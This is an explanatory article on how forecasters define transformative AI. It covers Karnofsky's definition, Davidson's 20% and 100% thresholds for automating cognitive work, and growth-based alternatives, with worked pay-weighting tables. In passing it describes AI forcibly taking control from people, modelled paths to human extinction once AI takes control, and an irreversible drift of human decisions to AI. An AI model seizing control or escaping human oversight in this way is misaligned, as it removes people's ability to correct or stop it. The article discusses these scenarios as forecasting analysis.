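# Transformative AI and the 20% and 100% thresholds of cognitive-labour automation

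## Background: tasks, automation and forecasts

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change human life about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined the term this way in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for a charitable funder that wanted to know how soon such a change might come. The definition describes an outcome rather than a particular ability, so forecasters have looked for more concrete milestones. The best known are two thresholds introduced by Tom Davidson (2023) in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the points at which AI could take over 20% and 100% of the world's paid cognitive work. Understanding these percentages requires some ideas from labour economics and computing.

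### The trouble with "human-level"

People can settle a disagreement about whether something will happen by 2040 only if they agree, in 2040, on whether it happened. Forecasts of election results meet this condition, but forecasts of "human-level AI" do not, partly because human abilities vary. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collect the rival definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They had language models draft most of the text, which they then checked. One definition common in surveys requires machines that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human. Another requires machines that match the best experts at virtually every cognitive task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers in its charter to "most economically valuable work", without specifying which work qualifies or how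 much of it counts as "most".

Davidson expects AI to overtake people at some tasks long before others. If so, a system that has only just matched people at its weakest skill will already be far ahead of them at many others, and there may never be a year in which "human-level" describes AI well.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform humans at every task and, separately, when labour would be fully automated. The median answers, as Sarma and colleagues report them, were 2047 and 2116. The answers are 69 years apart, even though a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job. Even when the definition stays the same, framing the question differently can shift the estimate by ten to fifteen years.

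Organisers of forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where members of the public post predictions, write down concrete criteria because someone must eventually score the answers. A criterion narrow enough to check is usually easier to satisfy than the broad idea behind it, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the platforms' dates are earlier than the surveys'.

### Effects on the world and abilities of machines

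Some of the confusion arises because forecasters are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: an AI system with some ability exists, probably inside the company that built it; firms later put it to use; and later still, that use affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. Decades can separate the first from the last. When American factories adopted electric power, productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades later. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay for AI may be much shorter. Still, a computer scientist who predicts human-level systems by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

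A forecaster can therefore set a marker at what AI does to the world or at what AI is able to do.

Economic growth is the obvious measure of AI's effects. Gross world product, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, has lately grown by about 3% annually. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* measures how long growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. By his count, growth last exceeded 5% in 2006, and he would not count a rebound from a war or disaster. At 20%, he expects people to struggle to keep up with events. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal note in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that other observers use a single threshold of 30%, about ten times the average of the industrial age. They would also watch wages, job numbers and the division of income between workers and owners, and they doubt that any one of these measures has a value at which transformation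 plainly begins.

Growth can have causes other than AI. Davidson expects it to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI or one of a few other breakthroughs, such as radical biotechnology, so a sharp acceleration with no other evident cause could reasonably be attributed to AI. Delay is a harder problem. AI's abilities could grow enormously while output hardly moves, because regulators may keep capable systems out of use or there may be too few machines and buildings for the systems to work with. In the extreme case he describes, AI has almost no economic effect until the day it forcibly takes control from people, so anyone watching the growth figures would have no warning.

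Markers of AI ability avoid that delay. Most existing ones are benchmarks, which are standard tests of a narrow skill, but Davidson wanted one quantity for what all AI systems together can do across all cognitive work. He chose the percentage of cognitive tasks they can perform, though he concedes that there is no straightforward way to measure it yet. A forecaster must therefore choose between official statistics, which may come years too late, and a percentage that would change at the right time but must first be estimated.

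### An accountant's week

A percentage of tasks presupposes a list of tasks and a way to add them up. Suppose an accountant works 40 hours a week at $50 an hour, and divides her time like this:

| Task | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices against bank records | 12 | $600 |
| Preparing tax returns and monthly accounts | 10 | $500 |
| Advising clients | 8 | $400 |
| Answering email | 6 | $300 |
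| Counting stock in clients' warehouses | 4 | $200 |
| **Total** | **40** | **$2,000** |

The whole table is her job, and each row is a task. The distinction matters because machines seldom take over a whole job at once. Davidson cites a 2018 study by Erik Brynjolfsson which found that most occupations include some tasks that machine learning could automate, that few occupations can be fully automated, and that firms usually have to redesign jobs to get the benefit. The rows can also be divided into smaller tasks. Preparing a tax return, for example, involves finding the documents, picking the right form and working out the deductions. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson uses "task" to mean the smallest such pieces, so that he doesn't have to deal with cases where AI can do half of a task.

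A cognitive task, in his usage, is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. Four of the accountant's rows consist almost entirely of such work. The stock count is mixed, because walking the aisles and moving boxes is physical, but recognising and counting the goods is cognitive. The category is therefore much wider than office work. A plumber has to be in the house, but diagnosing the leak and deciding each next step with the wrench are cognitive tasks.

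To add tasks up, Davidson weights each one by what people earn while they do it:

weight of a task = total pay earned while doing that task ÷ total pay earned

If the accountant has a junior clerk who matches invoices all week, 40 hours at $20, the two cost the firm $2,800. Invoice matching takes $1,400 of that (her $600 and the clerk's $800), so its weight is 50%. Its weight would be 65% if measured by hours, since it fills 52 of the 80, and 20% if each of the five tasks counted equally. Weighting by pay keeps a long list of trivial tasks from outweighing a few valuable ones. It is imprecise within a single job, though, because an hour of the accountant's emails counts as much as an hour of her advice, even if clients come for the advice. Davidson calculates the weights for the whole world, using 2020 pay throughout.

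A machine automates a task when it does the task in place of a person. It assists a person, or in economists' terms augments her, when she still does the task but does it faster or better. The distinction depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks. Suppose software now matches the invoices overnight and leaves the accountant a list of those it could not match, which she clears in three hours. If matching is a single twelve-hour task, the software has assisted her. If it is two tasks, the software has automated the nine-hour one and left her the other. The nine hours are worth $450, or 22.5% of her paid work, but she still has a job and may see more clients. The clerk, who did nothing but match invoices all week, may lose the job. The software automates the same task in both cases, so the percentage of tasks automated is not the percentage of people out of work, and employment figures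 are hard to use as a measure of what AI can do.

Headline numbers often combine automation with assistance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an analysis of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, which estimated that 19% of American jobs would have at least half their tasks significantly affected, and that 80% would have at least a tenth affected. A task counts as affected if a person can do it faster with help, so neither figure measures how much work AI could do alone.

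Suppose the accountant's firm has $5,600 a week left after paying its suppliers. Half goes to the two people who work there, which economists call the labour share, and half goes to whoever owns the business and its equipment. Davidson takes gross world product to be about $100 trillion a year and the labour share to be about half, so 1% of the world's paid work is worth about $0.5 trillion a year. He used this figure as a quick check on the AI of 2023. Estimates of the AI market then ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, which suggested to him that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. This check is rough, because employers also pay for physical effort, which makes 1% of cognitive work worth less than $0.5 trillion, and because a product can be worth more to the economy than its sales.

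### Why a funder wanted thresholds

Karnofsky and Davidson both wrote for Open Philanthropy, an organisation that finds causes for wealthy donors to support and makes grants on their behalf. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and had been funding AI safety work for ten years (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

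The organisation compares causes by their importance, by how little money they already attract, and by how much more money would help. A funder that wants to reduce lead poisoning can measure the lead in blood and in the spices and paint it comes from. Nobody can take comparable measurements of a technology that does not exist yet, so the case for spending on it depends on a forecast. In 2016 Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He thought this urgent by the standards of philanthropy, which often works by building up a field of research over decades. He wrote that AI would still have been a focus area if he had thought the chance negligible, but with a lower priority. The organisation was therefore allocating senior staff's time on the basis of this probability,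 even though, by his own account, the definition of transformative AI left a good deal to individual judgment.

Davidson's thresholds came out of the same line of work. He published his report in June 2023, and *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions a first release that January. He built it on an earlier forecast for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" of 2020, and kept its central assumption that AI becomes more capable as developers use more computation to train it. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP a computer performs to turn data into a working AI system. These numbers are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so four orders of magnitude is a factor of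 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor GPT-2, or roughly two and a half orders of magnitude more.

Davidson needed two thresholds because he was asking about the time between them. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains how funders and others who worry about advanced AI might use that time. Clear evidence of danger could appear while there is still a chance to act on it. Researchers could study systems that are not yet dangerous but are similar enough to dangerous ones to be instructive. Progress would also spread to more companies and countries, making it less likely that one of them gains a decisive lead. If the thresholds were ten years apart, much of this work could wait until the first was reached, but if they were one year apart, most of it would have to be finished before the first was close.

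## Transformative AI defined by its effects

Open Philanthropy judged a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply. In American policy, its staff had looked for changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought that some causes called for an even larger scale, so he asked whether developments in a given field could compare with the most significant in history. He expected that most fields would have none that could, but thought AI might, and he used the agricultural and industrial revolutions as his standard of comparison.

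He defined transformative AI twice. The short version covers any AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" those two revolutions. Because this left so much to judgment, he added a longer version with three conditions, any one of which is enough:

- AI could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
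- AI could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of the world's wages, or both. It could do them unaided and for roughly what it would cost to employ people.
- A technology built around AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky's definition included a share of the world's work from the start, in its condition on jobs and wages, seven years before Davidson published his thresholds. The condition covered physical as well as cognitive work, so AI that could do only cognitive tasks would have to do more than half of them to meet it.

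He also accepted either of two measures, the share of jobs or the share of wages, and they can give different results. Suppose the accountant's firm hires a second clerk on the same pay as the first. The clerks now hold two of the three jobs but earn only $1,600 of the firm's $3,600 weekly payroll, or 44%. AI that could do all of the clerks' work but not the accountant's would pass the test on jobs and fail it on wages, while AI that could do only the accountant's work, which earns the other 56%, would pass only on wages.

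Neither version of the definition implies the other, as Karnofsky acknowledged. AI that transformed the world by helping scientists develop cheap fusion power would fit the short version, but if it could not have done the research without them, it may meet none of the three conditions in the long one. AI that could do most of the world's work, but that nobody had yet put to use, would fit the long version but would not fit the short one until the transition happened. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the long version would quite likely meet the short one too. He used the long version for his forecasts, so his 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was partly a forecast of what AI would be able to do, even though the term refers to its effects.

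Karnofsky wanted the term to be broader than alternatives such as artificial general intelligence, which in the sense he cited means AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. AI could be transformative without that ability if it far outperformed people in a few important fields, and it would not need consciousness or emotions. He included such systems because their risks and benefits might differ from those of a superintelligence, a mind far beyond human ability in nearly every field. He also included them because his forecast depended on there being many routes to transformative AI, some of which would not require copying everything a human brain does.

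### As large as the industrial revolution

In Open Philanthropy's experience, most people still misunderstood the short definition. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change. People who use that phrase usually count the spread of steel, electricity and the combustion engine in the late nineteenth century as the second industrial revolution, and the spread of computers as the third.

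Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. He left out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before recorded history.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone draw on Muehlhauser's earlier work and list physical health, economic well-being, energy capture and technological power among the things that changed course at the industrial revolution. They plot economic output and war-making capacity over roughly four thousand years on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth appears as a straight line. Both lines turn sharply upwards at the industrial revolution, which means that the growth rate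 itself increased.

Electricity changed almost every home and workplace, but it did not bend these lines as the industrial revolution had. AI only as important as electricity would therefore not be transformative in Karnofsky and Muehlhauser's sense.

Other writers set the bar for transformative AI much lower. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found that the accounting firm Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House all described AI in 2018 as already transforming finance, business or the world. Among academics, Allan Dafoe wrote of radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, without specifying how radical. Michael Horowitz applied the term to AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, a description that fits an ordinary chatbot.

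Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three levels to distinguish these uses. At every level the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that even a determined, knowledgeable and well-funded group could not undo it. Abolishing electricity now, for example, would cause a catastrophic number of deaths. AI is *narrowly transformative* if it could permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. It is *transformative* if the change could reach most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. It is *radically transformative* if it could also change the measures of human progress as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

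Karnofsky's transformative AI corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical level, so the two papers use the same term for changes of very different sizes. The levels make it easier to see what someone is claiming. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that existing surveillance tools and drone swarms could be narrowly transformative without further technical advances. They considered the radical level more speculative and thought the most likely route to it was AI that could perform most economically relevant tasks, whether as one system or as many separate services.

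### Growth rates and shares of work

Economists have tried to replace the historical comparison with a number. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the threshold of 30% annual growth to another Open Philanthropy report, on whether AI could cause explosive growth. An economy growing by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing by 30% doubles in less than three.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain how growth might reach that range. (P(doom) is the probability that AI wipes out humanity.) A company can keep buying machines, but it cannot manufacture more people to work with them, which limits how fast the economy grows. If machines could do all the essential work, output could grow about as fast as the stock of computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner say computing hardware has historically progressed at 20% to 30% a year, and they assume that energy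 and other equipment would keep up.

In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal doubted that any single indicator has a sharp boundary. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), their later paper, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), nevertheless defines AI as transformative if it increases growth in total factor productivity by at least three to five times the historical average. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour, machines and other inputs, and it rises when people find better ways to use them. If it had been growing by 1% a year, the new rate would have to be roughly 3% to 5%.

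An economy could meet either of the two thresholds without meeting the other. In the automated economy that Growiec and Prettner describe, growth comes mainly from adding computers and robots. Output could rise by 30% a year while productivity hardly changed, because economists subtract the contribution of extra machines when they calculate productivity. A wave of inventions, by contrast, could raise productivity growth to 4% and output growth to perhaps 6%.

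Both thresholds also rely on economic statistics that may miss much of what AI does. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, summarise work by Coyle and Poquiz on this problem. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, leaves out free digital goods and many improvements in the quality of personalised services. For example, a free AI tutor could teach millions of children while adding almost nothing to GDP.

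In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI by a break in long-run economic patterns rather than by a fixed number. In industrialised countries, output per person has long grown at a fairly steady rate, and workers have received a fairly stable share of income. AI can be transformative in their sense by ending either pattern or both. It could therefore qualify without raising growth, for instance if workers' share of income fell from a half to a tenth.

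Other definitions are based on how much human work AI replaces. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in 50% or more of economically useful work. They note that researchers had not agreed on a threshold. In the summer of 2018 they surveyed attendees at three AI conferences, 164 of whom completed the questionnaire. They asked what percentage of the tasks people do for pay AI could feasibly complete, and avoided the term "transformative AI". The median answer was 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Asked separately, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do half of these tasks within ten years, or by about 2028.

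The definition requires AI to replace people, but the questionnaire's respondents estimated what AI would be able to do. They also estimated a percentage of distinct tasks, without weighting each task by pay or hours. The lack of weighting may help explain why they thought AI could already do a fifth of human tasks in 2018, while Davidson's rough check five years later, based on money, suggested less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

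Growiec and Prettner give the strictest definition. They define transformative AI as AI that would let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and so would automate all human labour if deployed. They consider this somewhat more demanding than artificial general intelligence because it requires wide economic usefulness. They also quote Karnofsky's short definition as equivalent to theirs, although he chose the term "transformative AI" to include AI that falls well short of general intelligence.

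Such differences make lists of forecasts misleading. Growiec and Prettner collect expected dates for transformative AI that run from 2027 to 2047. The 2032 date comes from Metaculus and the 2040 date from Cotra's "Biological Anchors" model. The 2047 date is the one that the survey by Grace and colleagues gives for machines that outperform people at every task; the survey's date for the full automation of labour is much later. AI that met only Karnofsky's condition on half of wages could arrive before either event, so comparing the dates requires knowing what each forecaster was predicting.

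### Four difficult cases

In one hypothetical case, AI becomes able to do every paid job better than people and at no greater cost, but governments ban it before anyone uses it. In a second, AI can do only scientific research, and its discoveries change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In a third, AI weapons kill much of humanity and output collapses. In a fourth, AI takes over all paid work and changes life as much as the industrial revolution did, but over a hundred years.

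| Definition | AI under a ban | AI that only does science | AI that causes a catastrophe | Change over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, short version | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Karnofsky, long version | Yes | Yes, if it could do the research unaided | Yes | Yes |
| Output growth of 30% a year | No | Only if growth reaches 30% | No | No |
| Productivity growth, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | No | Only if productivity grows fast enough | No | Probably not |
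| Half of useful work, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | No | No | Only if it had already replaced people in half of all work | Yes |
| Radical level, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Every valuable task, Growiec and Prettner | Yes | No | Only if it could do every task | Yes |

Whether the banned AI qualifies as transformative depends on whether the definition counts potential effects. Karnofsky's long version covers AI "capable of" doing most work, and Growiec and Prettner add "if implemented". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone refer to AI's potential because nobody can be sure in advance what a system will do to society. Counting potential effects seems sensible for anyone worried about risk, since a government could lift the ban or a company could break it. But the banned AI would not help an economist explain what happened to wages that year.

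AI that does only science fails every test based on work, because scientists earn a small part of the world's wages. Yet Karnofsky thought a sudden advance in science or engineering was one of the main ways AI could cause a transition. Whether such an AI passes the growth tests depends on how quickly people can use its discoveries. In the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would slow innovation even if AI provided unlimited intelligence. A treatment for ageing might not affect growth until long after its discovery, and might never affect it much.

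Catastrophe is the most serious problem for definitions based on growth. AI that killed much of humanity would reduce output, so it would never count as transformative under the 30% test, although preventing such an event is one of the main reasons to forecast advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner model several paths to extinction, with people dying either as soon as AI takes control or later. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. Karnofsky avoided the problem by using the neutral word "transition" and by listing weapons and surveillance among his examples. A catastrophe would still have to be enormous to qualify, since even the Black Death is small compared with the industrial revolution on Muehlhauser's charts.

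The same change would raise annual growth far less if it were spread over a century. An economy that grows by 30% a year for ten years ends up nearly fourteen times as large. If the same increase takes a hundred years, the annual rate is about 2.7%, slightly below the world's recent 3%. Even if this were added to the usual 3%, annual growth would stay below 6%.

Writers disagree about whether a slow transition should count. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute to Karnofsky a definition in which the transition happens much faster than the earlier revolutions, but his 2016 text contains no such condition. Speed has since become central to how economists discuss the subject. In July 2026 a group that included sixteen Nobel laureates released the statement "We Must Act Now" (announced by Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The group warned that AI could bring a transformation larger than the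 industrial revolution in a vastly shorter time (quoted in Forbes, 2026).

It is clearer to ask separately how large a change is and how quickly it comes. If the definition of transformative AI required a faster change than the industrial revolution, AI that repeated that revolution exactly, including its pace, would not qualify. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the industrial revolution in Britain from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth. Their wording doesn't settle whether an equally large but slower change would count, because they judge how extreme a change is "relative to the time period", which could refer either to the era or to how long the change takes. Speed is still worth forecasting, because a fast change is harder to prepare for, and Davidson's two thresholds are an attempt to measure it.

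### Knowing in time

People can confirm AI's effects only after they occur. Two of Karnofsky's three conditions depend on a technology turning out to be the main driver of a transition, and people may take a long time to agree on that. Economic historians have long studied the industrial revolution without agreeing that steam power, or any other single technology, caused it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI may be easier to credit with a transition because it is a method that produces a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. Even so, a historian would have to separate AI's contribution from those of cheaper energy, new laws and other changes during the same period.

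Early growth figures could also be misleading, because growth may slow just as the transition begins. Firms often have to retrain staff and reorganise their work before a new technology makes them more productive. Growiec and Prettner note that productivity may stagnate or even decline during this period before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve.

Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that Open Philanthropy's forecast of transformative AI by 2036 meant there was a decent chance that an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution would be more or less locked in by then. The impact itself might come later.

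The QWERTY keyboard is one of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's examples of lock-in, on a small scale. Its inventor first patented the layout for typewriters in 1878. Many people now think other layouts would be better, but so much has followed from the original choice that a change is very unlikely. Anyone who wanted a different layout needed to act before typists had learned this one, when its importance was hardest to see.

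With AI, the equivalent might be a long series of ordinary business decisions. Growiec and Prettner expect managers to hand decisions over to AI because it cuts costs and improves productivity. Managers who would rather keep some control may have to give it up if their competitors do. The overall result could come about without anyone intending it, and Growiec and Prettner expect it to be irreversible because AI's abilities would keep growing faster than people's. Output could look healthy throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a milder version of this worry, that once the technology is fully developed, it may be too late for institutions to soften its harm.

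This is a good argument for preparing before the effects appear. It helps much less in deciding whether transformative AI has arrived, because a point of no return is even harder to observe than growth. To identify one, an observer must know that nobody could still change the outcome. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test for irreversibility does not solve this problem, since it applies only to a change that has already taken place.

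Smaller effects might give some warning of larger ones, if they come first. Steam power began with limited uses and went on to transform whole economies, but nuclear weapons transformed war without directly leading to broader change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open which pattern AI will follow, and note that a radical change could come without any lesser ones before it.

An observer who cannot rely on effects can still examine what AI is able to do. Economists at a Stanford conference in September 2025 started from AI's capabilities. The organisers, Agrawal and colleagues, asked them to assume AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The organisers took this to mean millions of systems at or above the level of the world's best minds in almost every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster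 than a person. The participants then worked out how such systems would affect firms, wages, science and taxes.

Such an extreme assumption is useful for exploring consequences, but it doesn't help anyone anticipate the stages before it. Karnofsky's condition, based on tasks that accounted for half of wages in 2016, is more practical because someone could in principle check it against a list of tasks before AI had replaced any workers. He specified that AI must do the work unaided and at a similar cost to people, but not how well it must do the work, or how much time and money an employer may spend adapting a job before AI counts as able to do it.

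## What it means that AI could automate a share of cognitive tasks

Davidson's thresholds specify much of what Karnofsky left unspecified. Davidson wanted to measure the time between AI that could have a massive economic effect and AI that is completely transformative, but he knew of no very principled way to define either point. He considered three measures: the rate of economic growth, the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform, and the share that AI could automate. He mainly used the last.

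Growth is the easiest of these to observe. A forecaster could time its rise from one annual rate to another, or measure how long the world economy takes to double. The *Takeoff speeds report* discusses a doubling test by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson turns this into a ratio between successive doubling times. If the economy doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, the ratios are 3 and 4. He counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast. None of the five doublings since 1913 had a ratio as high as 2. Ratios don't require an arbitrary start and end, but they are harder to picture and still depend on output.

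The share of tasks that AI can perform doesn't depend on output, and it fits the models economists already use for automation. But AI counts as able to perform a task even if the world has only enough computing power to run one copy of the system, so one AI customer-support agent would count as much as a million. The share of tasks that AI could automate also depends on how many copies could run, so it is a better guide to what all AI systems could do together.

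Davidson was also more confident in his forecasts of AI's capabilities than in his forecasts of its effects. To predict AI's effect on output, he would have to predict its abilities and then guess how much regulation, scarce equipment and the work of fitting AI into firms would hold it back. Those guesses might differ between fields, since regulation could keep AI out of many goods and services without restricting its use in software research. But the share of tasks that AI could automate is hard to measure, and Davidson concedes some risk that quantities of this kind belong to his growth model and have no firm counterpart in reality.

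### Cognitive tasks and their weights

The 20% threshold is the point at which AI could *readily automate* 20% of *cognitive tasks*, *weighted by their economic value in 2020*.

Cognitive tasks include a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the purely physical part of the job, as Davidson notes in his summary for Open Philanthropy. AI could therefore automate 100% of cognitive tasks before any robot could change a washer. A household with a leak would still need a person, though that person might follow an AI's instructions instead of having trained as a plumber. Davidson thinks a plumber's distinctive skill lies mostly in knowing what to do, and he expects cognitive work to account for most wages worldwide. He suggests that someone could improve on this judgment by going through occupations, looking at their wages, and estimating how much of each job a person could do remotely.

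More exactly, the *Takeoff speeds report* defines a task's weight as the percentage by which GDP would rise if the economy did 1% more of that task. If 1% more programming raised GDP by 0.02%, programming would have a weight of 0.02. Weighting tasks by pay gives the same result as long as the economy allocates its workers efficiently.

This partly addresses the worry that an hour of the accountant's email counts for as much as an hour of her advice. If one more hour of advice were worth more to the firm than her last hour of email, the firm would gain if she moved that hour from email to advice. In a firm that has already made all such changes, the last hour of each task is worth about the same, and her hourly pay is a fair weight for both. Few firms divide time that well, so weights based on pay are approximate.

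Davidson picked 2020 for convenience, though his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* use 2022. The two-year difference matters little. Keeping the year fixed matters more, because tasks tend to lose economic value once machines can do them cheaply.

### What "readily" requires

AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the necessary engineering and rearranging their workflows, and could finish within a year if they made this a priority.

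Suppose an insurer has an AI system that can settle claims as accurately as its staff. If the insurer's records are on paper and would take three years to digitise, AI cannot readily settle the claims. The same is true if the records are already digital and switching to AI would take six months, but would cost more than it saved. If switching would take six months and pay for itself, AI *can* readily settle the claims, even if the managers are too busy with a merger to start and staff continue to settle them all.

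So the definition allows up to a year for delay that even a determined organisation could not avoid. It leaves out delay caused by inattention, caution or law.

The one-year limit raises the level of ability that AI needs to meet the 20% threshold. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post that accompanied the report, Davidson points out that a fifth of a job is hard to hand over because the tasks are interconnected and the workplace assumes one person who knows the whole context. Firms do restructure work so that machines can take part of it, but this typically takes decades. A system that must fit in within a year has to handle the interconnected tasks without that restructuring, so AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks may have to be nearly as capable as AI that can do them all.

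Neither condition limits what AI may cost to run. Davidson expects AI to be cheaper than a person at any task it can perform, and supports this with a short calculation in the *Takeoff speeds report*. When he wrote, an A100, a chip widely used for AI, rented for about $1 an hour and performed about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. A standard estimate for the human brain is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, so ten chips would match a brain for about $10 an hour.

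The calculation is rough and depends on chips getting cheaper and algorithms improving before AGI arrives. Davidson's best guess is that running AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, which would cost $100 an hour at the same rental price, more than most people earn. He also acknowledges that demand for chips could push their price back up, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. In that case, he says, it would make more sense to track when automating a task becomes profitable than when AI can first perform it.

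### One copy or enough copies

To automate a task, AI must be able to do at least as much of it as people were doing. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write at least a billion a day that are just as useful.

Earlier automation can raise this bar. Once AI handles email, people who used to write it may move into programming, and replacing all the programmers would then take more copies of the AI.

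The 100% threshold requires that AI could *automate* all cognitive tasks, which means running enough copies to do all the world's cognitive work. Davidson defines AGI by what AI can *perform*, so one running copy would be enough. In principle, AGI could therefore exist for years before the threshold is met, in a laboratory that could afford to run only a few thousand copies.

He thinks this is unlikely, and that the distinction usually changes his results by less than a year. Training an advanced system takes so much computing power that whoever can train it can also run a great many copies. His best guesses imply that when the first AGI was trained, the world would have enough computing power to run about ten trillion of them, more than a thousand per person. But those guesses assume that training AGI takes 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP (with 2020 algorithms), hundreds of billions of times more than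 any training run completed when he wrote. If AGI needs much less computing power to train, it will arrive when the world has fewer chips, and the number of copies it can run could become a limit.

### An economy that pays 100 for cognitive work

An invented economy shows how far apart the measures can be. Its employers pay 100 in total for cognitive work, divided among six kinds:

| Cognitive work | Pay | AI can perform | AI could automate | Firms have deployed AI |
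|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Customer support | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Programming | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Management | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thinking part of manual jobs | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **35** | **20** | **5** |

AI can readily do all of the data entry, all of the customer support and half of the programming, so it can perform 35% of cognitive tasks.

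The economy has enough chips to replace four sevenths of the people doing that work, measured by their pay, and four sevenths of 35 is 20. If the chips were spread evenly, people would still do part of every task, and strictly speaking AI could not automate any of them. In the table, the chips therefore go to data entry and half of programming, which they can cover completely. AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, so the economy has just reached Davidson's first threshold.

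Firms, meanwhile, use AI for half of the data entry and no other tasks, so the measured share of work that AI actually does there would be 5%.

Better AI and more chips would change these figures in different ways. If a laboratory released a system that could do all six kinds of work, the share AI can perform would jump to 100%, and Davidson would call the system AGI. But the share AI could automate would stay at 20% if the number of chips and the computing power needed to replace each unit of pay did not change. If the number of chips doubled and AI got no better, the share it could automate would rise to 35% and stop there, leaving some chips unused. Neither change would affect the 5% until firms acted.

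### Jobs, exposure and use

Published figures about AI and work usually don't measure what Davidson's scale measures. To see how they relate to it, suppose that 100 people work in the invented economy, and that AI can help some of them with tasks it cannot do alone, for example by drafting memos for managers and summarising papers for researchers.

| Occupation | People | People whose work AI could speed up substantially | People who use AI every week |
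|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerks | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Support staff | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Programmers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Managers | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Researchers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Manual workers | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **66** | **40** |

Economists call an occupation *exposed* to AI if AI could affect much of the work in it. Five of the six occupations here are exposed, and so are 66% of the workers, but AI can perform only 35% of the cognitive work. Managers account for much of the difference, because exposure also includes work that AI can assist with but not perform.

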